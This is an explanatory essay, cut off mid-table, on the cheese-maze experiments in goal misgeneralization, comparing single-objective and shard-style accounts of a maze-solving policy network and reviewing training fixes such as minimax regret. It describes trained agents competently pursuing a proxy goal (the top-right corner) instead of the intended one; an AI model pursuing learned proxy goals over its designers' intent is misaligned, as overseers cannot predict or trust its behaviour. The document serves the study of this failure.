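# One hidden objective or several situational motivations in maze-solving agents

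## The cheese maze and the two ways of describing its agent

The cheese maze is a small computer game that researchers use to study what a neural network has learned to aim for. The network steers a mouse through a maze shown from above. Throughout training, the cheese was near the top-right corner and the network was rewarded whenever the mouse reached it. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in almost every maze. Researchers then tested the same network in new mazes with the cheese placed elsewhere. In some, the mouse goes to the cheese. In others, it passes the turn-off to the cheese and continues to the empty top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) also describes mazes in which the mouse reaches neither.

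The network's parameters are the same in all these mazes. One can describe the network as having a single objective that favors different things in different mazes, or as having several tendencies left by training, with the maze determining which one prevails. The choice matters because the two descriptions can lead to different predictions about what a trained system will do in situations that nobody has tried.

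### The game and the network

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent receives an observation, takes an action, and sometimes gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation. In the maze, the policy is a neural network, called the policy network, that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each action. The program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same maze can end differently. The network also learns a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the current position. The training algorithm changes the network's parameters to make a move more probable in similar positions if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less probable if it leads to less.

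Reward affects the network only during training. It is not one of the network's inputs, and reaching the cheese after training does not change the network. We therefore cannot tell what the trained network steers toward just from knowing what the reward was.

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generates new levels by program, so that an agent cannot rely on memorized sequences of moves. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted its maze game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each maze sits on a grid of 25×25 squares and ranges in size from 3×3 to 25×25, with solid wall filling the unused squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. The level generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off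 and opens a wall only where that joins two parts not yet connected. The finished maze has no loops or cut-off areas, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two open squares.

Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far any one batch of experience can shift the policy. It ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. In the settings that Koch and colleagues list, each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.999. Cheese fifty steps away is then worth about 9.5 and cheese a hundred steps away about 9.0, so shorter routes score slightly better. These steps are counted along the corridors (path distance). The distance to the cheese measured across the walls (straight-line distance) does not affect the discounting, which will matter for telling the two descriptions apart.

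The network receives a 64×64-pixel color image that always shows the whole maze. The image passes through 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks of five. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers. The grid is called a channel, and its numbers, one for each place in the picture, are called activations. Each block shrinks the grids. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 activations. The grids keep the layout of the picture, so a spot in a channel still corresponds to a spot in the maze. After the third block, the network flattens the grids into one list, which a further layer turns into the action probabilities and the value estimate. The network has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current AI systems, but Mini and colleagues chose it partly because it is too large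 for a person to understand at a glance.

The network has no memory and selects each action from the current image alone. A mouse that has turned toward the cheese keeps going that way only because each new image again makes that move probable. Any planning must be redone at each step, within a single pass from image to action, and any features of the situation that affect which goal prevails must be visible in the image.

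Koch and colleagues at first always put the cheese exactly in the upper right corner. For a later version of the work, Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, and for network *n* they put the cheese on a random open square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with *n* = 5, and "the network" here means that one.

Because the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five region, a policy that always walked into the extreme corner and stopped would often miss it. The last few steps therefore have to depend on where the cheese is. From far away, heading up and to the right works almost as well as heading for the cheese. Training thus rewarded sensitivity to both the top-right direction and the cheese's position, but at different distances from the end. In the smallest mazes, the top-right five-by-five region covers the whole board. If the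 game applied the rule literally there, training included some cheese away from the corner, but only in mazes where everything is a few steps from everything else.

Off distribution, in kinds of situations that training did not include, the cheese can be anywhere. Many of these mazes still don't show whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the mouse would make the same moves in either case. The informative mazes have what Mini and colleagues call a decision square, where the route from the start to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Because the maze has no loops, the routes separate only once. The probabilities that the network gives to the two moves at that square are the nearest thing to a direct reading of its preference.

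### Where the test came from

The idea for the maze grew out of a worry about trained models that are themselves optimizers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained model will be an optimizer, and what its objective will then be. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, to distinguish it from the base optimizer, the training algorithm that produced it. A mesa-optimizer searches over possible actions or plans for ones that achieve its own objective, called the mesa-objective.

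A summary for the Alignment Newsletter illustrates the difference with tic-tac-toe. Suppose a training process searches for a program that plays well. Early on it may find one that follows a few good rules, such as taking the center and completing a row when two squares are filled. Later it may find minimax, which looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best. Only the minimax program is an optimizer, because it chooses moves using a standard for good and bad positions. The first program has no such standard, even if its rules work well.

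A mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the reward. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that one of the paper's main points was the distinction between the function a model is trained on and the objective it tries to follow internally. Training affects the internal objective only through the behavior that objective produces. Two objectives that produce the same behavior on every training maze therefore earn the same reward, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns.

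Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggested testing for this directly by training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then moving it to environments where those objectives would lead to different behavior. Hubinger posted the maze within weeks, on 23 September 2019, although Koch and colleagues list it under 2020. The agent learns to get to the end of small mazes in which a green arrow marks the end, then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might flounder, go to the end as intended, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. Hubinger wanted to see the last outcome demonstrated, because the agent's skill would have carried over to the larger maze without the intended objective.

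In Hubinger's version of the maze, the intended goal was a place and the misleading marker was a visible object. The cheese maze reverses these roles. One early reader of the proposal said they were unsure, on seeing the large maze, whether the agent was supposed to reach the arrow or the exit. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because the answer depends on what the designer intended and can't be determined from the training mazes.

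A goal like "go to the top-right corner" is a proxy goal, which earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Koch and colleagues name three conditions for such a goal to cause trouble: training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer to new environments, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training, and that correlation must break afterwards. They add that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy instead of the true goal if the proxy is simpler or easier to compute from the input, and they conjecture that moving as far up and to the right as possible is especially simple for a policy to learn.

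This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Koch and colleagues called it an objective robustness failure, but the later version of the paper uses the newer name. A mouse that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner has kept its skills, unlike one that blunders into walls. The distinction matters in practice because an incompetent system can do harm only by accident, while a competent one with the wrong goal can do more harm as it becomes more capable.

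Using the term does not require a view of what is inside the network. Koch and colleagues ascribe a goal to an agent when describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behavior, and they explicitly do not assume that the agent represents the goal anywhere. Hubinger, by contrast, thought that without internal search there would be no objective to generalize badly, so the proposal called for an architecture able to learn some kind of search. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed, replying that a network could learn heuristics that look nothing like search and still behave competently in new places. If Shah is right, a mouse in the wrong corner is evidence of goal misgeneralization but provides very little evidence about mesa-objectives.

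### One objective, several influences, or neither

On the one-objective description, the network pursues a single objective that stays the same from maze to maze. In the strong form of this view, the objective is a mesa-objective, and the network plans by working out where different moves lead, rating the results by one standard, and favoring the moves that rate best. It would have to do all of this in one pass through its fifteen layers. A weaker form is only the claim that the network behaves as if guided by a fixed objective, whatever its internal computation.

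A mouse that sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner could still be pursuing a single fixed objective. Suppose that the objective values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, and that each step needed to reach a destination multiplies its value by 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and the discount is much steeper than the one used in training.) At a decision square six steps from the corner and three from the cheese, the cheese is worth 7.3 and the corner 4.3, so the mouse goes for the cheese. If the cheese is instead twenty steps away, it is worth only 1.2, so the mouse continues to the corner.

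An objective of this kind still rules out some behavior, because it depends only on the number of steps. If two decision squares are the same number of steps from the cheese and the same number from the corner, the agent should make the same choice at both, regardless of where the cheese is on the board or how close it is in a straight line. An observer who believed in such an objective would measure routes, estimate the trade-off between cheese and corner from a few mazes, and expect it to hold in all the others.

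The context-dependent description starts from how training works. Its best-known source is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The person's brain registers a reward, and the thoughts that led to it become stronger and more general. Those thoughts then influence decisions in similar situations. In shard theory, a person's values consist of many such influences, each activated by particular circumstances.

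A shard is a learned computation that pushes toward certain outcomes and becomes active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory* applies the idea to both artificial networks and brains, and describes a feedback loop in which a shard that leads to reinforcement becomes more likely to activate again on similar inputs. It is less clear how to identify a shard among a network's parameters, and *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, an experimental study of a maze-solving network, calls the mechanistic definition an open question. The looser term "decision influence" avoids this difficulty. It means any feature of the situation, or any computation responding to it, that makes one action more likely.

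On this account, moves up and to the right came before the reward for most of a long training route in the maze, so training strengthened whatever computations favored them. In the last stretch, near both the cheese and the corner, moves toward the cheese came before the reward, so training strengthened computations that respond to cheese. The finished network has both sets of computations. Nothing in training required it to reconcile them under a common standard, because they rarely favored different moves.

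If the agent has several situational motivations, its behavior should depend on how closely a new situation resembles the old ones. Cheese near the corner should attract the mouse more than cheese the same number of steps away in the opposite part of the board, because training tied cheese to that region. Cheese that looks closer might also attract it more, even at the same number of steps, since something in the picture activates the computation. A mouse that ignores the cheese from one square might go for it from a slightly nearer one. Inside the network, one would look for parts that can be weakened separately, so that reducing the response to cheese leaves the attraction to the corner intact.

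The two descriptions disagree about whether one unchanging standard governs the agent's choices. Both are compatible with the network taking account of where its moves lead, since an influence that pushes toward the cheese might work by tracing the route there. The evidence from inside the network is more ambiguous than it may seem, because a fixed objective with two terms, one for cheese and one for the corner, could also occupy two separate parts of the network.

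Defenders of either description can also adjust it to fit what the mouse does. If the mouse favors cheese near the corner, a defender of the single objective can reply that the objective values such cheese more highly. If the mouse does something odd in large mazes, a defender of shards can add a shard for large mazes. With enough of these adjustments, either description will fit any behavior and so predict nothing. Each therefore has to be judged on a version that its defenders wrote down before seeing the mouse's behavior.

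Both descriptions may be wrong, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, which fits badly with any account that has only those two goals. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier write-up by Turner's team, reports that the researchers expected a cheese goal and a corner goal and at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. They came to think that the agent's goals were richer than that pair, which is still consistent with the context-dependent description. But the network might instead have learned habits about corridors and junctions that usually lead to the upper right without representing any destination, or it might plan well in some mazes and fall back on habit in others. When the team asked outsiders for forecasts before releasing its results, one of the three possible answers was "something weirder" than either description.

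If that answer is correct, where the mouse stops should depend on things with no obvious connection to the cheese or the corner, such as the size of the maze or the shape of its dead ends. An observer would then predict the mouse's next move better from a list of its habits than from any statement of its goal.

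## Varying where the cheese appears during training

If the cheese is on the same square in every training maze, going to the cheese and going to that square earn the same reward. If the cheese can appear on other squares, the two can earn different rewards. Comparing networks trained with different sizes of the region where the cheese can appear therefore shows how much their tendency to go to the corner depends on the size of that region.

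### From one square to a large region

In Procgen's original maze game, the cheese can be on any open square. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then tested the agent with the cheese on random squares. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They got the same result when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

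This did not establish that the corner itself was the goal, because "go to the top-right square" and "keep moving up and right" produce much the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues considered it enough to show that some plausible proxy fits. They looked more closely at CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. They ran no similar test in the maze.

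CoinRun also suggests that such an agent may not ignore the object completely. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin less often than this estimate predicted, even though moving right had been enough to collect it in every training level. If the maze agent is similar, describing it as ignoring the cheese may be slightly too strong.

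Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, or it comes from a "device", a fixed rule linking observations to actions. The definition applies when the agent explanation makes the path more probable but the path earns little of the intended reward. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The agent explanation scored 0.9999 for paths that always led to the old goal square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation separates purposeful paths from aimless ones, but the test could not have revealed an agent with two destinations, because every candidate objective was a single destination.

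Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1×1 to 16×16. The larger the region, the more often the agent reached randomly placed cheese in later tests. To their surprise, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. On the largest board, a 5×5 region covers 4 percent of the squares and a 16×16 region covers 41 percent. Widening the region probably both puts cheese farther from the corner in large mazes and increases the number of small mazes in which the cheese can be anywhere.

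Mini and colleagues describe fifteen networks, for sizes 1 to 15, so their analysis does not cover size 16. They left out the networks for sizes 1 and 2, which did not go for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares and so gave them no choices to study. The networks for sizes 3 to 15 sometimes reached such cheese and sometimes did not, so the researchers could analyze each as choosing between the cheese and the corner. Even at size 15, the mouse was more likely to reach cheese closer to the corner.

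The geometry of the maze may explain why size 2 behaves like size 1. These mazes have no loops, and four open squares in a block would form one, so at most three squares in a 2×2 region can hold cheese. A mouse walking to the corner square has to cross one of its two neighbors, so there is at most one square where it could miss the cheese, and only by one step. Training therefore put little pressure on the size-2 network to learn to find the cheese.

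At this end of the range, the one-objective description is plausible because "go to the corner" accounts for nearly everything the network does. The context-dependent description also fits if distant cheese has close to zero influence. Both descriptions are harder to defend at size 5. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 percent of the test mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region, so neither "always go to the cheese" nor "always go to the corner" describes its behavior. A single objective would have to include both goals and specify how they trade off. That trade-off would also have to differ between networks, because the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the training region is wider.

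### Does going to the corner maximize the training reward?

In the discussion below the online write-up by Mini and colleagues, Alex Turner used the contrast between sizes 1 and 5 to argue against a common view of reinforcement learning. The view holds that training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and that inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that the architecture and training method favor, only break ties. When the cheese is always in the same corner square, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward, so the biases can settle on the corner. Going to the cheese earns more when it can be anywhere in a 5×5 region, because a mouse that has reached the region may still be several steps away from it. Turner argued that, if the common view were right, training with the larger region should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. It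 did not, so he concluded that the network must have learned several goals that activate more strongly in different situations, some of which do not maximize the training reward on their own.

Suppose that 15 of the 25 squares in the top-right 5×5 region are open and that the route to the extreme corner crosses 5 of them. A mouse that walks to the corner and stops there would find the cheese, and get the reward, only a third of the time. In a plot of 10,000 random mazes that a contributor posted in the same discussion, the real network found the cheese every time it was in that region. Turner is therefore right that the network did not simply learn to go to the corner.

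However, other single goals also fit the training mazes. "Go to the cheese if it is in the top-right 5×5, and otherwise go to the corner" earns full reward there. So does a fixed trade-off in which cheese is worth more than the corner but loses value with distance. Even "head up and to the right, then look for the cheese" earns almost full reward, because at the discount used in training, a ten-step detour loses only about 1 percent of it.

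This weakens Turner's conclusion considerably. The tie-breaking view requires only that the network be among the best policies in the training mazes, and it is. Cheese at the bottom of the board never appeared in training, so neither going to it nor ignoring it affected the reward. Turner's argument rules out a short list of simple goals, but a defender of a single objective can propose others, which then have to be checked against the mouse's behavior in the test mazes. That behavior already counts against the conditional rule above, since the mouse often takes cheese outside the 5×5 region. It doesn't yet rule out the fixed trade-off, because defenders of that objective can choose the rate at which distance reduces the cheese's value.

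One reader in the thread asked whether anyone holds the view Turner was attacking. If reward always took priority over inductive bias, training would nearly always produce a network that had memorized the right moves for the training mazes, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. Inductive biases clearly do more than break ties. If this is right, a network drawn partly to the corner is unsurprising under many theories besides shard theory. The reply does not undermine Turner's narrower point that listing the goals that maximize training reward is a poor way to find out what a network has learned.

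*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between reward and bias mathematically. In its theory, an idealized learner weighs a policy's regret, which is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, against the policy's complexity. To a first approximation, the learner favors the policy with the lowest *n*G + λ log *n*. Here *n* is the amount of experience, G is the regret, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings perform equally well.

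Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corner policy has G = 0.02 and λ = 5, while a cheese policy has G = 0 and λ = 20. At *n* = 1,000, the corner policy scores about 55 and the cheese policy about 138, so the learner prefers the corner policy, which has the lower score. At *n* = 10,000, the scores are about 246 and 184, so the learner prefers the cheese policy. At the smaller *n*, the learner prefers the simpler policy even though it earns less, which the tie-breaking view rules out.

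Elliott and colleagues then looked for such switches in ordinary training on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and on a random square in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

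If training had stopped in the middle phase, the agent would have seemed to have a corner goal and a weaker interest in cheese. Further training turned it into a plain cheese-seeker, so mixed behavior can be a stage on the way to a single goal. However, this agent saw plenty of cheese far from the corner during training, so it is only loosely comparable to the size-5 network.

### Mazes that separate the cheese from the corner

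To study how often training needs to place the cheese away from the corner, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts mazes by whether they separate a true goal from a proxy. V(π; θ) is the average discounted reward that policy π earns for the true goal in maze θ. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible V. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. A fraction α of the training mazes and a larger fraction β of the later mazes are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

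Theorem 1 concerns standard training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. It assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in the later mazes and falls more than βC short of the best average for the true goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no reward in the non-distinguishing training mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, within the tolerance ε.

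Suppose the cheese is worth 0.95 in every maze and is away from the corner in 1 of every 100 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, against 0.95 for a perfect mouse. With ε = 0.02, training may stop at this policy. If 90 percent of the later mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse averages only 0.095. Its shortfall is 0.855, well above the 0.45 the theorem guarantees for C = 0.5. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible but does not establish whether training will produce it.

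Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. The regret of a policy in a maze is G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′. For each policy, an adversary picks the mix of mazes Λ that makes average regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case smallest:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

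Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best average reward in the later mazes, whatever their mix. This holds because a policy that sees the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on every mix the adversary could choose, including the mix of later mazes. In the numerical case, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner mouse's regret is 0.95, far above 0.02.

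The guarantee covers only mazes the adversary can choose, and it assumes the reward is correct in those mazes. It also weakens when the policy sees only part of the maze.

For the size-1 network, α = 0 and Theorem 1 applies directly. At size 5, the cheese is often off the route to the extreme corner, so α is large for the proxy "go to the corner" and the theorem gives no reason to expect that goal to persist. Choosing the proxy "go to the cheese inside the region, and otherwise to the corner" makes α = 0 again, but that proxy already combines the two goals, so the theorem cannot help decide whether the network has one objective or two.

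### How rare the separating mazes can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in a game called Cheese in the Corner. The corner is the top left of a 13×13 grid, each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall, and the mouse can start on any open square. When the cheese is not in the corner, it can be anywhere on the grid. They trained agents for 200 million steps with values of α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, plus 0 and 1 for comparison.

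Domain randomization draws training mazes from the fixed mix. The regret-based methods keep a stock of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and train on those repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these mazes. The methods estimate regret either by comparing the mouse's latest reward with the best it has earned in that maze, or by calculating the shortest route to the cheese.

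With domain randomization, the mouse kept favoring the corner until about 10 percent of training mazes were distinguishing. At 1 percent, all the regret-based methods produced mice that sought the cheese, and some worked at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did well at every positive α that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to 1 in 100,000. At α = 0 it had no distinguishing mazes to copy, because its alterations never moved the cheese. When they allowed alterations that moved the cheese to a random square, ACCEL succeeded even at α = 0.

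Choosing mazes by regret matters because an adversary that simply looks for low reward can pick mazes in which walls cut off the cheese and no policy can do well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low reward, such mazes made up about 80 percent of the stored mazes in most runs, and the mouse failed to learn even the ordinary ones.

The 10 percent threshold is specific to this game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. In a second maze game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, domain randomization needed about 1 percent. The input repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese's position in one. With a single channel for each, every method was fairly robust even at small α, and adding channels for the dish made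 domain randomization more likely to produce an agent that sought the dish. Making the proxy more conspicuous can therefore change which goal the agent learns, even when the rewards are identical.

The regret-based approach can fail in a third game, where the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only chests earn reward. In the original version, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In the later version, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from past rewards. High rewards are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so ACCEL underestimated how much reward the mouse was missing.

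Abdel Sadek and colleagues also confined the stray cheese to a region around the corner and varied the region's size, much as Langosco and colleagues had done. Domain randomization did poorly at every size, whereas Langosco and colleagues saw steady improvement. The results likely differ because Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over the whole region in every training run, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept it exactly in the corner in most mazes. The mouse therefore rarely met cheese in the outer part of the region, so widening it would have done little.

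### Mixed behavior within a single policy

The theorems and most of these experiments contrast one true goal with one proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored each policy by its average reward for cheese and, separately, by the reward it would have earned for reaching the corner. These averages can hide a mixture, since a middling score could come from networks that each seek the cheese in half the mazes or from a group in which half the networks always seek it. A mouse can also score on both measures in one maze, because reaching the corner does not end the episode and the mouse can go on to the cheese.

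One of their tests does show mixed behavior within a single policy. For each training set-up, they ran one trained policy in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some policies did well with the cheese in certain positions and badly in others. The share of positions where the mouse succeeded tended to grow with α and with more advanced training methods, though failures remained at some positions. This resembles what Mini and colleagues found in the size-5 network. But the test recorded only reward for cheese, so the results don't show whether a mouse that failed chose the corner or got stuck.

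Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested single policies more directly, though they varied the goal object rather than its location. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested each of 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze for 100 episodes per pair and recording which one the agent reached first.

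They then gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 means a 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-scoring object, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents to rank these objects consistently, so this result supports the weaker form of the one-objective description.

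The support is limited because each result is an average over many mazes and each object has one score regardless of its position. An agent whose preference reversed when one object was closer could still rank the objects consistently on average. This issue arises in the cheese maze, where the object stays the same but its position changes.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually guided the agents' choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze where they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the agent was offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the line blocked its way. Convolutional networks evidently don't prefer the same kind of feature in every set-up.

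The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Something similar may happen within a single run of cheese-maze training. From early in training, moving up and to the right brings the mouse closer to reward, and once the mouse does this reliably, responding to the cheese itself improves its reward less.

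## Predicting whether the agent turns toward the cheese

If the maze determines whether the size-5 network goes to the cheese, measurements of the maze should predict what the mouse will do. Mini and colleagues tested this by measuring distances in several thousand mazes and checking how well those distances predicted whether the mouse got the cheese. Two of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, had posted most of the analysis earlier in 2023 as *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*. Grietzer and Turner call their procedure non-rigorous, and a statistician they consulted knew of no quick method that would be rigorous here. The main difficulty is that many of the distances in a maze are correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them matter.

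### The mazes and the method

The team drew 10,000 random seeds (a seed is the number the level generator uses to build a particular maze) and ran the network once in each maze. They excluded mazes without a decision square, because the mouse has nothing to choose there, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, because they wanted to study behavior unlike that in training. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so an observer who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

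Videos of the runs gave the team the impression that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is near the mouse or the corner. They did not know which distances mattered, so they measured eleven. Ten were the path and straight-line distances between five pairs of landmarks: the decision square and the cheese, the cheese and the corner square, the decision square and the corner square, the top-right 5×5 region and the cheese, and the top-right 5×5 region and the decision square. The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the bottom left of the full 25×25 grid to the cheese.

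They then used logistic regression, a standard way to turn measurements into the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each measurement by a number called a coefficient and adds the results to a constant called the intercept. A formula converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent, and −2 gives 12 percent. If a distance has a negative coefficient, the predicted chance of getting the cheese falls as that distance grows.

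A program chooses the coefficients whose predictions best match the known outcomes. The team added L1 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients and tends to set the least useful ones to exactly zero. They fitted the coefficients on a random 80 percent of the mazes, scored the predictions on the other 20 percent, and averaged the scores over repeated splits.

The outcome in these regressions is whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a mouse that turns toward the cheese and then wanders off counts as a failure. Each maze has only one run, and the program picks each move at random from the network's probabilities, so no method could reach 100 percent accuracy. If the mouse would get the cheese in 70 percent of runs of some maze, even the best prediction for that maze is wrong 30 percent of the time.

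### What the distances predict

Six of the eleven features individually beat the 71.4 percent baseline. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, at 77.5 percent. All six had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the decision square or the corner.

The cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid did not improve predictions, which were 71.3 percent accurate. This distance was a crude measure of closeness to the top right. In a full-size maze, cheese in the top-left corner is 24 squares from the bottom-left corner, and cheese 17 squares up and 17 across from that corner is about as far away. But the top-left cheese is 24 squares from the top-right corner, while the other is only about 10.

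The four features that measure how far the decision square is from the corner or the 5×5 region also failed to beat the baseline. Distance to the corner could still affect the mouse's choice, because accuracy can miss a sizable effect. If a feature moved the predicted chance of turning toward the cheese between 60 and 80 percent, the prediction would be "cheese" every time and accuracy would stay at 71.4 percent.

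Mini and colleagues based their main result on three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, with a coefficient of −1.405
- the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, with a coefficient of −0.577
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, with a coefficient of −0.516

The regression has an intercept of 1.355. It correctly predicts whether the agent turns toward the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, which reduces the errors from about 29 in every 100 mazes to about 18.

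Mini and colleagues do not state the units of these coefficients, but the distances cannot be measured in squares. If they were, the mouse would have about three chances in a million of going to cheese ten squares from the corner, even before the other two distances lowered the figure. The team probably standardized the features, expressing each distance as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. In that case, if the distances roughly follow bell curves, the coefficients imply that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71 percent of mazes, which matches the observed rate.

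On that assumption, a maze in which all three distances are average has a total of 1.355 and a predicted chance of 79 percent. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers the total to −0.05 and the chance to 49 percent. Moving it one standard deviation closer than average raises the chance to 94 percent. Lengthening the path to the cheese by one standard deviation lowers the chance from 79 to 69 percent, and lengthening the straight-line distance instead lowers it to 70 percent. These two distances usually grow together, and the chance is 57 percent if both grow by one standard deviation.

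Peli and Alex also believe that the effect of distance is fairly smooth, without a cutoff beyond which the mouse stops responding to the cheese. The regression cannot establish this by itself, because its formula produces a smooth curve whatever the data. Checking for a cutoff would require grouping the mazes by distance and comparing how often the mouse got the cheese in each group.

### Distances that grow together

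When the first results appeared online, a reader warned that coefficients are hard to interpret if the features correlate, and that even the signs may be misleading. The path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, out of a maximum of 1. Their effects can be separated only using unusual mazes, such as those in which the cheese is just across a wall but many steps away.

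The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how serious this is. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. A VIF of 4, which the team treated as a warning sign, means the coefficient's margin of error is twice as wide as it would be if the feature were unrelated to the others. In the three-feature regression, the two distances to the cheese have VIFs of about 4.65. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a VIF of only 1.05, so its effect is easy to separate from theirs.

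The problem was much worse when the team used all six of the predictive features at once:

| Feature | Accuracy alone | VIF | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to 5×5 region | 77.5% | 107.5 | +0.282 |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 77.3% | 108.0 | −2.522 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 5.2 | −0.523 |
| Path, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 5.4 | −1.200 |
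| Path, cheese to 5×5 region | 73.5% | 8.0 | −0.003 |
| Path, cheese to corner square | 73.2% | 7.9 | +1.142 |

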